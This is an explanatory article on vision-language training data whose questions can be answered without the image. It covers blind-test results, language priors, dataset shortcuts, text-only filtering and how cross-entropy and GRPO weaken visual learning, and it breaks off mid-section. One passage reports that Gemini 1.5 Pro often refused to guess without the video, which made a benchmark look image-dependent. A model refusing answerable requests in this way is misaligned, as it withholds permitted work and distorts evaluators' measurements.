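# Vision-language training examples that can be answered without the image, and what filtering them does

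## Vision-language models and the test with the image removed

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image or video encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures or footage. Developers train such models on large collections of examples, each with an image, a question about it and the correct answer. Some of the questions need the image, but in others the wording, the answer options or general knowledge already point to the answer. An example that a model answers correctly without the image is a *text-solvable example*.

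Text-solvable examples inflate the test scores of models that process images poorly, and training on them may teach a model to answer without using the image. Some developers therefore remove them, usually by running a model on the questions alone and discarding those it answers correctly. This is called text-only filtering, or blind filtering, and developers hope it will make a model trained on the remaining examples use the image. The evidence that it does is mixed. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, trained only on the examples and words where the image helped most, and their models relied on the image more. But Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, trained video models on filtered data and found that the models still learned to answer many questions without the video.

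### Parts and training stages

The usual design has three parts. An image encoder, which is a neural network already trained on pictures, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter (many papers say "projector") translates those lists into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the translated patches and the words of the question as a single sequence, and writes an answer. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this for an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$ as

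$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the adapter, $f$ the language model and $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the question's words in numerical form. The square brackets join the two sequences end to end.

The language model can be far larger than the parts that process the image. Lee and colleagues used an adapter of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion parameters that had no vision. Such a system had nearly all of its ability to handle questions before it received any images.

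Not every model follows this plan. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compared eleven open models with eight architectures. Fuyu-8B has no separate encoder and takes in raw image patches. Emu3-Chat turns the picture into discrete symbols that share a vocabulary with words. Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the picture out of the word sequence and feeds it to the language model through extra connections (cross-attention). In all of them, the question is still text, which the language model handles best.

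Training usually starts with alignment. Lee and Hwang describe the common version: the model receives a picture with a simple request such as "Describe this image", and the picture's caption serves as the correct answer. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, so only the adapter learns. Supervised fine-tuning comes next, on triples of image, question and answer, and here the language model changes too. In some recipes the encoder also changes, as *V-GIFT* (2026) notes. Over $N$ triples, training minimises

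$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid x_i, q_i)$$

This number falls whenever the model puts more probability on the correct answer, and it falls by the same amount whether that probability came from the picture or from the words. The words are sometimes enough. Lee and Hwang point out that the fine-tuning data of LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, mixes questions answerable by common sense with questions that require close attention to visual detail.

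Many developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning, often with a method called GRPO, in which the model samples several answers to a question and the update reinforces those that score above the group's average. *GroundingPI* (2026) follows this order, from captions through fine-tuning to GRPO. The last stage can be much smaller than the fine-tuning stage. *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens (word pieces) for supervised fine-tuning and 0.006 billion for reinforcement learning. For their reinforcement learning data, Lee and colleagues rendered 16,384 competition-style mathematics problems as pictures. The written prompt only asked the model to solve the problem in the image, so it contained no information about the problem itself. Most questions about photographs reveal far more in their text.

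Developers can also mix images in while the language model is still learning language, which the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls native multimodal pretraining. This approach needs far more paired data and can make early training unstable.

### Withholding the image

The main test is to give the model the same question and answer options without the image, and compare its score with the score expected from random guessing.

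In a made-up set of a thousand questions, every question is "What colour is the banana?", with four colours to choose from, and 900 of the bananas are yellow and 100 green. A model that never sees the photographs can answer "yellow" every time and score 90%, where random guessing would score 25%. In a second made-up set of the same size, each photograph shows two cups and the question is which one is fuller, left or right, with the answers evenly split. Without the photographs, the model can only guess, and it scores about 50%. With the photographs, the model in this example scores 95% on both sets.

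A model's *text-only accuracy* is the share of items it gets right with the image withheld, which is 90% for the bananas and 50% for the cups. The *visual gain* is the accuracy with the image minus the text-only accuracy, in percentage points. It is 5 for the bananas and 45 for the cups, although a leaderboard would show 95% accuracy for both sets. Text-only accuracy should be compared with chance, because a model without the image gets half the cup questions right by guessing, and those correct guesses are not evidence that the wording gives away the answer.

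Benchmarks differ in how much a system needs the images. Lee and colleagues ran their GLM-5.2 system with and without images on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions across academic subjects, and on BLINK, a set of perception puzzles such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. On MMMU-Pro, chance was 12.2%, text-only accuracy was 42.3% and accuracy with images was 56.8%, so about two thirds of the system's margin over chance needed no image. On BLINK's single-image tasks, chance was 41.9%, text-only accuracy was 41.7% and accuracy with images was 50.9%, so the system did no better than chance without the images.

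Yet the visual gain was larger on MMMU-Pro, at 14.5 points compared with 9.2. Images can still raise a model's score when many questions are answerable from the text alone, but they add little if the model interprets images poorly, even when the text gives no clues to the answers. On one BLINK task, which asks about the reflectance of surfaces, adding the images lowered the system's score by 14.1 points.

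Text-only accuracy has a limit that is easy to overlook. It shows what a model can do without the image, which is different from what the model does when it has one. A model that would guess "yellow" blind may still look at the banana in front of it. The word for this second property is *visual grounding*, the degree to which a model's answer depends on what the image shows. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define it formally:

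$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, V)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid Q, V')\big)\right]$$

Here $V$ and $V'$ are two images drawn independently for the same question $Q$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. $G$ is zero exactly when swapping the image never changes the model's distribution over answers. The model that always outputs "yellow" has a $G$ of zero and a score of 90%.

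Ahmed and colleagues pair this with a quantity that belongs to the data and not to any model, the information the image carries about the answer $A$ once the question is known:

$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the photograph always determines the answer, the second term is zero, and the image provides about 0.47 bits of information per question for the bananas and 1 bit for the cups.

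It is hard to tell from ordinary pictures whether a model's answer is grounded in the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked how many legs a peacock has. The model can count the visible legs, or it can recognise a peacock and recall that birds have two. Both methods give "two" for a normal peacock, so the score doesn't show which one the model used. Their answers differ only when the picture has been edited to show a peacock with three legs.

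### The question-only baselines of 2015

Researchers noticed the problem almost as soon as they had datasets of questions about images. One of the first was DAQUAR, with 12,468 question-answer pairs about photographs of indoor scenes. Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015), in *Ask Your Neurons*, trained a neural network on it that reached 19.43% accuracy, more than double the previous best. They then trained a version that received only the questions, and it reached 17.15%.

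They also asked people to answer without seeing the photographs, and people did much worse, at 7.34%. With the photographs, people reached 50.20%. (The paper's text gives the lower score as 7.86%, apparently by mistake. Its results table has 7.34%, as does the table in the journal version, *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), and the dataset's web page, *Visual Turing Challenge*, lists 7.86% as the score of Malinowski and Fritz's 2014 program.)

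A network with no image beat people with no image by almost ten points, probably in large part because it had seen the training answers and they had not. Malinowski and colleagues saw something like common sense in the network's answers. But some answers, such as "table" and "2", are very common in DAQUAR. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, found that giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 18.24% on a reduced version of the dataset, against 12.73% for the 2014 program, which analysed the images.

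The first large dataset for the task, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), showed the same pattern on a different scale. It has some 760,000 questions about 250,000 images. The researchers tried to prevent the problem by telling question writers to stump a "smart robot" and ask only questions that need the image, but this didn't help enough. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%, slightly better than a model that had the image but not the question. A question-only network scored within five percentage points of the same network with images.

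| Dataset and model | Source | Trained without images | Trained with images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQUAR, best versions | Malinowski and colleagues | 17.15% | 19.43% | 2.28 |
| VQA, simpler network | Agrawal and colleagues | 48.76% | 53.74% | 4.98 |
| VQA, deeper network | Agrawal and colleagues | 50.39% | 57.75% | 7.36 |
| COCO-QA, word-count model | Ren and colleagues | 37.52% | 55.92% | 18.40 |

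People scored 40.81% without the VQA images and 83.30% with them, a far larger gain than the networks made. So the images held plenty of information that the networks of the time failed to extract, and the small differences in the table reflect the networks' weak vision as well as questions that can be answered without the image. For the simpler VQA network, images added less than a point on yes/no questions and nothing on questions with a number for an answer, so almost all of the improvement came from the other questions.

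COCO-QA, which Ren and colleagues built by turning image captions into questions, stands out in the table for its large difference. They removed answers that appeared too often, which cut the share of the most common answer from 24.98% to 7.30%. That step may explain the difference, but the images were also less cluttered than DAQUAR's and the training set was much bigger.

Later datasets addressed this problem. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, and VQA-CP uses different answer frequencies for its training and test questions.

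For the 2015 baselines, researchers trained a separate model on the questions alone, which measures how well a model can learn to answer from the dataset's text. Today they usually withhold the image from a vision-language model that is already trained, which measures how well that particular model answers without it. With both methods, models have continued to answer many questions correctly without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images of six benchmarks from four leading 2025 models, which kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

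### When an expectation helps and when it displaces the image

A model's *language prior* is the answer it expects before it sees the image, based on its general knowledge of language and the world. For example, a model may expect swans to be white, and *Seeing is Believing* (2026) uses a picture of a black swan to show how that expectation can mislead it. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) instead uses the term for over-reliance on the expectation, as a kind of pathology. The neutral sense is more useful because the expectation is not a fault in itself.

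Ren and colleagues showed as much in 2015. One of their models judged colours from the image alone, without knowing which object the question was about. Faced with a white bird in a blue sky, it might well say "blue". They then multiplied its estimate for each colour by how often the named object goes with that colour in the training data:

$$p(\text{colour} \mid \text{object}, \text{image}) \propto p(\text{object} \mid \text{colour}) \; p(\text{colour} \mid \text{image})$$

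Blue birds are rarer than white ones, which makes the answer "white" more likely. Accuracy on colour questions rose from 42.7% to 49.0%. Some of that gain must come from telling the model which object to consider, but a good expectation still improves the answer when the visual evidence is weak or ambiguous.

A *shortcut* is a regularity that predicts the answer in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, "table" is a good guess in DAQUAR but may not be in other datasets. The people who guessed without photographs had only a language prior, while the question-only network had also learned shortcuts from DAQUAR, which is likely why it beat them.

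The two are not always easy to separate, since a model learns both from data. Shin and colleagues concede that, from a Bayesian point of view, a model that learns a prior in training and combines it with visual input is doing what its training objective rewards. Their judgment depends on what the learned regularity draws on and whether the visual evidence still affects the decision. An expectation about which actions go with which objects remains valid wherever those facts hold, while a regularity in how one team wrote its answer options may fail when another team writes them.

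Vankadaru and DuTell tested what happens when the image conflicts with the prior. Their models were more likely to give the image's answer when the image was clearer and when the prior was weaker, roughly as a sensible observer would. Both effects were statistically reliable in ten of the eleven models, but together the two factors explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in the models' choices. Models could still answer wrongly when the image was perfectly clear. For example, a model asked what sits on a pirate's shoulder may answer "a parrot" when the picture plainly shows an eagle, and the reply sounds just as confident as a correct one.

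## How the wording of a question gives away its answer

A model can answer a question correctly without the picture if the question contains a hint, the answer is common knowledge, or the wrong options are implausible. A careful reader could do the same on first seeing the question. A model trained on the dataset can also learn patterns left by the people or programs that wrote it, which nobody could know without having seen the dataset.

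### Cues that any informed reader could use

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) withheld the videos from a range of models and looked at the questions the models still got right, as groundwork for a training method called VidGround. They found four common kinds of these questions, with examples from Video-R1-260K, a widely used training set of 263,071 questions about videos and images.

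Some questions imply their answer. One asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the correct option is that it becomes more colourful, which is roughly what decorating means. Others need only general knowledge, such as a question about what a person descending a cliff relies on for support (a rope). A model can also use elimination when the wrong options are implausible. Asked where someone is pouring cooking oil, it can rule out the sink, the floor and the counter, which leaves the wok. In the remaining cases, the model guesses something typical and happens to be right, for example by answering that the cat in a video is grooming itself.

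Zhang and colleagues found the same kinds of giveaway in VideoMME, a general benchmark for video models. In one question, the wrong options include ordinary places such as a factory, while the correct one is the back of a Spider-Man with four robotic arms, which few people would invent as a wrong answer. Another question asks which item is not in a makeup bag, and a sleep mask stands out from the freckle pen, the sponge and the lip balm.

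The lucky guess fits this group least well. The only reason to guess grooming in the cat question is that cats do it a lot, and the guess is wrong whenever the cat is asleep. Over a large dataset, such guesses are right about as often as the typical thing happens, as with guessing "yellow" for bananas.

*VisNec* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied two sets of image instructions, LLaVA-665K and Vision-Flan-186K. One of its examples asks whether a cow's horn is large or small, which can largely be answered from general knowledge. Another asks "Is it outdoors?" about a photograph of a furnished room, and the answer key wrongly lists "Yes". A model does better on that example without the photograph, so mistakes in the answer key can also make an example look text-solvable.

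The form of the options can also give away the answer. *RevisitQA* (2026), a video benchmark, checks how long the options are, how often one option is the single longest or shortest, and how many words the options share with the question. People who have taken many multiple-choice tests may suspect that the longest option is correct, though whether that works depends on who wrote the test.

### Regularities that a model learns from the dataset

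*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) separates knowledge-based shortcuts, such as knowing roughly how tall refrigerators are, from statistical ones. Its clearest statistical cases come from VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which rely on question templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench questions are about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 questions and a bookcase is closer in none of 42, a pattern that a reader could not learn from general knowledge.

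To find out how much a model can learn this way, Brown and colleagues split each benchmark into five parts. They trained Qwen2-7B, a language model without vision, on the questions and answers of four parts and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the parts until every question had a score. They compared the result with the model's score before this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gave to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer was to the correct one.

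| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the benchmark's text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores.)

On MMMU, the exam-style benchmark behind MMMU-Pro, training on the text barely changed the score, although another measure, the share of questions where the model's top choice was correct, rose by 5.4 points. Yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Most of those answers probably come from what it had already learned.

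VSI-Bench is the opposite case. Without the images, off-the-shelf Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on its multiple-choice questions, about the same as its 24.2 on MMStar, which its designers curated to require the images. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions, compared with 5.4 on MMStar.

Text-only filtering with an off-the-shelf model can also miss cues that models learn to use during fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues, for instance, built their answer options from templates, and their fine-tuned models learned to use regularities in the options' wording that the base model had not used.

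The wording can also reveal whether a question can be answered from the picture. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) examined datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, which developers use to teach models to decline and to test whether they do. They trained a small network to distinguish the two kinds using a model's internal representation of the question and options, without the image. It was right 90.2% of the time on the MM-UPD dataset and 54.0% of the time on UNK-VQA. A model trained on MM-UPD could learn when to decline without checking the picture.

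Repetition can also strengthen a cue that models can use without training. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) audited four multiple-choice benchmarks about videos of traffic accidents. On one of them, MM-AU, four vision-language models averaged 53.3% without the video and 48.6% with it, where chance is 20%. One answer phrasing is correct 234 times in MM-AU. Without the video, every model chose a similarly worded option on one question where it was wrong.

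These were off-the-shelf models, so they probably hadn't learned how often that phrasing was correct. More likely, they rated it as plausible, and the same guess was right many times because the phrasing was repeated. The subject matter doesn't seem to be the cause, since the same four models averaged 30.9% without the video on SUTD-TrafficQA, which also covers traffic accidents and has a chance level of 25%.

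### Text-only accuracy on three video benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models on VideoMME and on two benchmarks with more specialised content, VideoMMMU (expert-level questions from many disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of MMVU (college-level questions). The table shows text-only accuracy for seven commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
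|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 47.7% | 44.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that models can answer 40–60% of the questions from text alone. General knowledge was the largest of their four categories on VideoMMMU and MMVU, as expected for academic questions. Even GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model with no vision, scored 45.0% on VideoMME. The models may have memorised some of the answers if the benchmarks' questions were in their training data.

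VideoMME's designers had tried to avoid this. They reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without video and took the result as evidence that their questions require the video. But 15% is well below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the model cannot have been trying to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues found that it often refused to answer. When they told it to make its best guess instead of refusing, it scored 41.4%.

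### Correcting for lucky guesses

Part of any multiple-choice score is luck. Suppose that a model can truly answer a share $k$ of the questions from the text and picks at random among $n$ options on the rest. Its observed accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

VideoMME has four options per question. GPT-5-mini's 45.2% therefore becomes

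$$k = \frac{0.452 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.269$$

or about 27%. GPT-5's 48.2% becomes 31%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's 58.2% becomes 44%. For VideoMME, then, "40–60%" is too high as an estimate of how many questions the text really answers, and 27–44% is closer for these seven models.

The correction is smaller on the other two benchmarks, where random guessing succeeds less often. With the table's chance level in place of $1/n$, Gemini-3.1-Pro's score falls from 61.1% to 57% on VideoMMMU and from 63.4% to 54% on MMVU. More than half of the questions in each benchmark still seem answerable without the video.

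Real models don't guess at random, however. If the text of every question rules out two of the four options but doesn't help choose between the other two, a model would score 50% and the formula would put $k$ at 33%, even though the text fully answers none of the questions. Tempting wrong options can push a model below chance, which makes $k$ negative. It is safer to treat $k$ as a measure of how much the text helps than as the share of questions that can be answered without the image.

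Another way to reduce the effect of lucky guesses is to ask each question several times with the options in a different order, and count it only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses at random will get a four-option question right three times in a row about once in 64 tries. Reordering also exposes a model that favours a particular position, such as option B. It doesn't stop a model from choosing the most plausible answer without the image. If a model finds "grooming" the most plausible answer to a question about a cat, it will choose that answer wherever it appears. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the options for Gemini-3.1-Pro on their training data, they found 97% agreement across the different orders.

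### How much training data is text-solvable

Without the video or image, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 81,361 (30.9%) of the 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K. Zhang and colleagues discarded these questions and used the rest for training.

The formula cannot correct the 30.9% figure, because the dataset mixes multiple-choice questions with questions that have no options. A random guess is right a quarter of the time with four options and almost never when the model has to produce a number or a phrase. A proper correction would need GPT-5-mini's accuracy on each format separately. The combined figure gives only rough limits for the corrected value, which would be about 8% if every question had four options and 30.9% if none had options.

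The figure also depends on which model answers the questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the audit with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open model. It passed a multiple-choice question if it answered correctly with the options in each of two orders, and any other question if it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. It passed on 24.5% of the dataset.

These were often different questions from the ones GPT-5-mini answered. The published counts imply that at least one of the two models succeeded on 108,211 questions and that both succeeded on 37,569 of those, about a third. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 68.7% overlap between the questions that the two models failed. But each model failed most of the dataset, so their failures would overlap substantially even if they were unrelated. With Gemini-3.1-Pro as a third judge, at least one model succeeded on 44.7% of the questions.

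They also had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer every question ten times without the video or image. It was right at least once on 74.5% of the video questions and 33.4% of the image questions. Neither figure estimates how many questions can be answered from the text alone, since random guessing among four options would be right at least once in ten tries on 94% of questions. The model was right all ten times on 7.1% of the video questions and 1.0% of the image questions. Both measures suggest that the image questions in this dataset reveal less about their answers, though the two groups may also differ in their share of multiple-choice questions.

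Comparable figures for image instruction data are hard to find. Dong and colleagues write that a "substantial portion" of examples in existing datasets can be solved from the text alone, but they give no figure. Their method compares how well a model predicts the answer with and without the image. A difference near zero may mean that the text was enough, or that the model predicted the answer equally badly both times.

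In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) assembled an open training collection of 24 million samples. They had a vision-language model rate each of its 89 million question-and-answer turns from 1 to 5 for how much it depended on the image. Captioning and general questions about pictures rated high, while mathematics and questions about charts and tables rated lower. The lower ratings for mathematics make sense, since the text often states the whole problem. The chart ratings are harder to interpret, because Wiedmann and colleagues describe looking up a single value in a chart as a low-dependency task, yet a model usually needs the chart to do it. The ratings are a model's opinion of each question, so a low rating doesn't show that a model could answer without the image.

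The definition of a question answerable without the image can change the result even more than the choice of judge. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) classes only 15 of its 286 questions (5.2%) as reliably answerable from the text alone. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, labels 7.3% of its questions text-sufficient. Ahmed and colleagues used a much looser criterion, counting any question that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, and 46.1% of 4,751 benchmark questions qualified.

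If five models all guessed independently, at least one would be right by chance on 76% of four-option questions and 97% of yes/no questions. Open-ended questions largely avoid this problem. In *MMReason* (2025), GPT-4o answered 2,941 of them from the text alone and got 13.4% right, and few of those answers can have been lucky guesses.

### Questions that a language model writes from text

The video questions in Video-R1-260K give away more than the image questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because developers often have a language model write video questions, since paying people to write them is expensive. GPT-4o, for example, generated the questions and answers in LLaVA-Video-178K, a widely used video training set.

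Questions written from a caption or another text description are especially likely to leak their answers. They tend to repeat part of the description as background, as in "after being decorated", which narrows down the answer. Good wrong options are also hard to write from a caption. Someone watching the video can offer an object that is in the scene but isn't the one being used. A model with only the caption has to invent alternatives, and these may be easy to rule out because the correct option keeps the odd, specific details of the real scene. The model that later answers the question has also learned from much the same text as the model that wrote it, so it is likely to predict the wording the first model chose.

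Work by He and Chen offers some indirect evidence. They had a large language model write answerable and unanswerable questions for photographs that came with detailed descriptions, and 30,386 questions passed a first quality check. They then trained a network to predict from the question alone whether the photograph could answer it, and kept only the 8,357 questions that were hardest to predict. They chose the cutoff, so the numbers don't measure how many questions gave away whether they were answerable, but they judged it necessary to discard nearly three quarters of them.

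Questions made from captions can still depend on the image. COCO-QA's questions also came from captions, and it showed the largest gain from images among the 2015 datasets. Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it. A direct test would have people and a language model write questions about the same videos, then compare how often a model answers each set correctly without the video.

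## How training on these examples teaches a model to skip the image

Supervised fine-tuning corrects a model in proportion to its error. If the text already makes the correct answer likely, there is little error left, and the parts of the model that handle the image hardly change. Reinforcement learning with GRPO works differently, but its reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer came from the image or the text. Both effects follow from the training formulas, but experiments show mixed results on how much they damage a real model's use of images.

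### How a good text answer weakens the visual signal

A model gives each possible answer $k$ a score $s_k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If $a$ is the correct answer, the loss is $-\log p_a$. Differentiating it shows how strongly training pushes on each score:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_a} = -(1 - p_a), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq a)$$

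The chain rule carries this push back to every weight $\theta$ in the model, including those in the adapter that translates the image for the language model:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = -(1 - p_a)\frac{\partial s_a}{\partial \theta} + \sum_{k \neq a} p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The probabilities of the wrong answers add up to $1 - p_a$, so the expression shrinks as $p_a$ approaches 1. If the text alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 rather than 0.5, $1 - p_a$ is 0.05 rather than 0.5, and the adapter receives a tenth of the signal, provided its weights affect the scores about equally in both cases. The same calculation applies to each word of a multi-word answer.

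In the made-up set of 900 yellow and 100 green bananas, suppose the model has learned to give "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. Each yellow banana then produces an error of 0.1 and each green one an error of 0.9. The errors add up to 90 for each colour, so the green bananas supply half of the signal from this set although they are only a tenth of it. The thousand questions about cups, with an error of 0.5 each, supply 500, compared with 180 for all the bananas.

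The model therefore learns slowly from the banana photographs, but it does learn. Its average loss can reach zero if it uses them, but cannot fall below 0.47 bits if it ignores them. So cross-entropy, the loss used here, eventually favours using the image whenever the image adds information. The model could reach zero loss without the photographs only if every banana were yellow.

At the start of training, the model is closer to answering from the question text alone than from the image. The language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about everyday things such as bananas, so for many questions it only needs to learn how the dataset words its answers. The adapter has been trained on captions, but it may not yet pass on the detail a question needs, and the language model may not yet be able to use that detail. If the model gets better at answering from text first, this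 reduces the error that would have trained it to use the image.

The formula is exact, but the claim that vision-language models learn to use the text faster than the image is an inference. Lee and Hwang offer a similar hypothesis, that models rely on language because text dominates many training examples and the loss treats every word of an answer alike.

### Earlier studies of unequal learning speed

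*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described this kind of competition between features in simpler networks. It introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a network learns frequent features first, which leaves too little gradient to learn rarer ones properly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with two classes of points on a plane. In one version, a network needs both coordinates to separate the classes. Shifting the points slightly leaves a narrow gap between the classes, so the horizontal coordinate alone is enough to separate them. The network then learns to use that coordinate and ignores the vertical one, even with longer training or a different optimiser.

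The paper also proves a version of the effect. When two features help classify some of the same examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. A vision-language model doesn't meet these assumptions, so the theorem shows that starvation can happen but not how much of it to expect.

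Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied networks that receive two inputs through two connected branches. They measured how much accuracy each branch lost without the other input. In a network that recognised hand gestures, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth measurements, but the depth branch lost only 1% without the colour video. They argued that this happens because the network relies on whichever input it can learn from faster and then stops learning from the other.

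When networks were trained on two identical copies of an input, they relied on both copies equally on average across many runs, but with two different inputs they tended to rely more on a particular one. A difference in learning speed would produce this pattern.

Wu and colleagues got their clearest result on handwritten digits. Each example had a grey image and a coloured one, and the colour was a strong clue to the digit in the training data but a poor one in the test data. Ordinary training reached 45.3% accuracy, although a network that had only the grey images reached 99.1%. When they monitored how fast each branch learned and gave the slower one extra updates, accuracy rose to 91.0%. This is good evidence that training dynamics cause some of the neglect. But these were small classifiers without a pretrained language model, and on the gesture data the same method added less than a point.

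### What GRPO reinforces

In GRPO, each answer $i$ in the group sampled for a question receives a reward $r_i$. The update uses the answer's *advantage*, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes every word of that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes every word less likely.

Take a group of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight are correct, they all equal the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their correctness. If six are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets

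$$\frac{1 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.58$$

and each wrong answer gets

$$\frac{0 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73$$

GRPO can give a correct answer the same reward whether or not the reasoning used the image. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) criticises GRPO because a correct final answer can earn the reward even when the reasoning describes the image wrongly.

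A group can even discourage the model from using the image. Suppose four of the six correct answers relied on the wording and two on the image, while both wrong answers came from misreading the image. The four answers based on the image then have a combined advantage of $2 \times 0.58 - 2 \times 1.73 \approx -2.3$, while the four based on the wording have $+2.3$. If the wrong answers had instead come from guessing without the image, the group would have encouraged using it. GRPO reinforces whichever approach did better on that question, so a model with weak vision can learn to use the text instead of the image wherever the text is reliable.

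Text-solvable questions often produce no update of this kind. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, write the probability that a group of $G$ answers contains both correct and wrong ones as

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that any one answer is correct. With eight answers, a question that the model gets right half the time gives a mixed group 99% of the time. At $p = 0.95$ this falls to 34%. Uninformative groups are common in practice: in a GRPO run on geometry problems, *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) counted 846 groups out of 2,048 in which every advantage was zero. Some of these may have been questions that the model always got wrong, which also give it nothing to compare.

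### Wasted examples and overridden images

A text-solvable example may be wasted, making the model neither better nor worse at seeing. This happens in GRPO when all eight answers in a group are correct, because their rewards are equal and their advantages are therefore zero. Adding more examples that need the image would make up for the loss.

An example that can be answered without the image could also do lasting damage by strengthening the model's tendency to rely on the text over the image. The model would then give the answer the text suggests on other questions too, even when it has detected contrary evidence in the image. Adding examples that require the image might not be enough to undo this.

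In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested trained models for overriding by asking them to fill in a missing word in a caption. One picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption says that some women are playing a game but leaves its name blank. A model may write "volleyball", as it would without the picture.

Fang and colleagues then asked simple questions about what the pictures showed. When Gemma 3 4B had kept its wrong text-only answer, it still confirmed 92.9% of the time that the correct item, such as soccer, was in the picture. But it rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time. When the image had led it to correct its answer, it rejected false statements 59.8% of the time.

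They conclude that models can recognise the right evidence and still answer according to the language prior. The pattern fits that conclusion, but a model that tends to say "yes" would produce a similar one, because the correct answer was always "yes" to questions about the true content and "no" to questions about the false alternatives. The study tested models only after training, so it cannot show whether text-solvable examples created the priors.

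### Training with the same images and an easier route

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on what such examples do in GRPO. They drew scenes of labelled points on a coordinate grid and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The model had to find the point before it could read the value. Before GRPO training, it almost never answered correctly without the picture.

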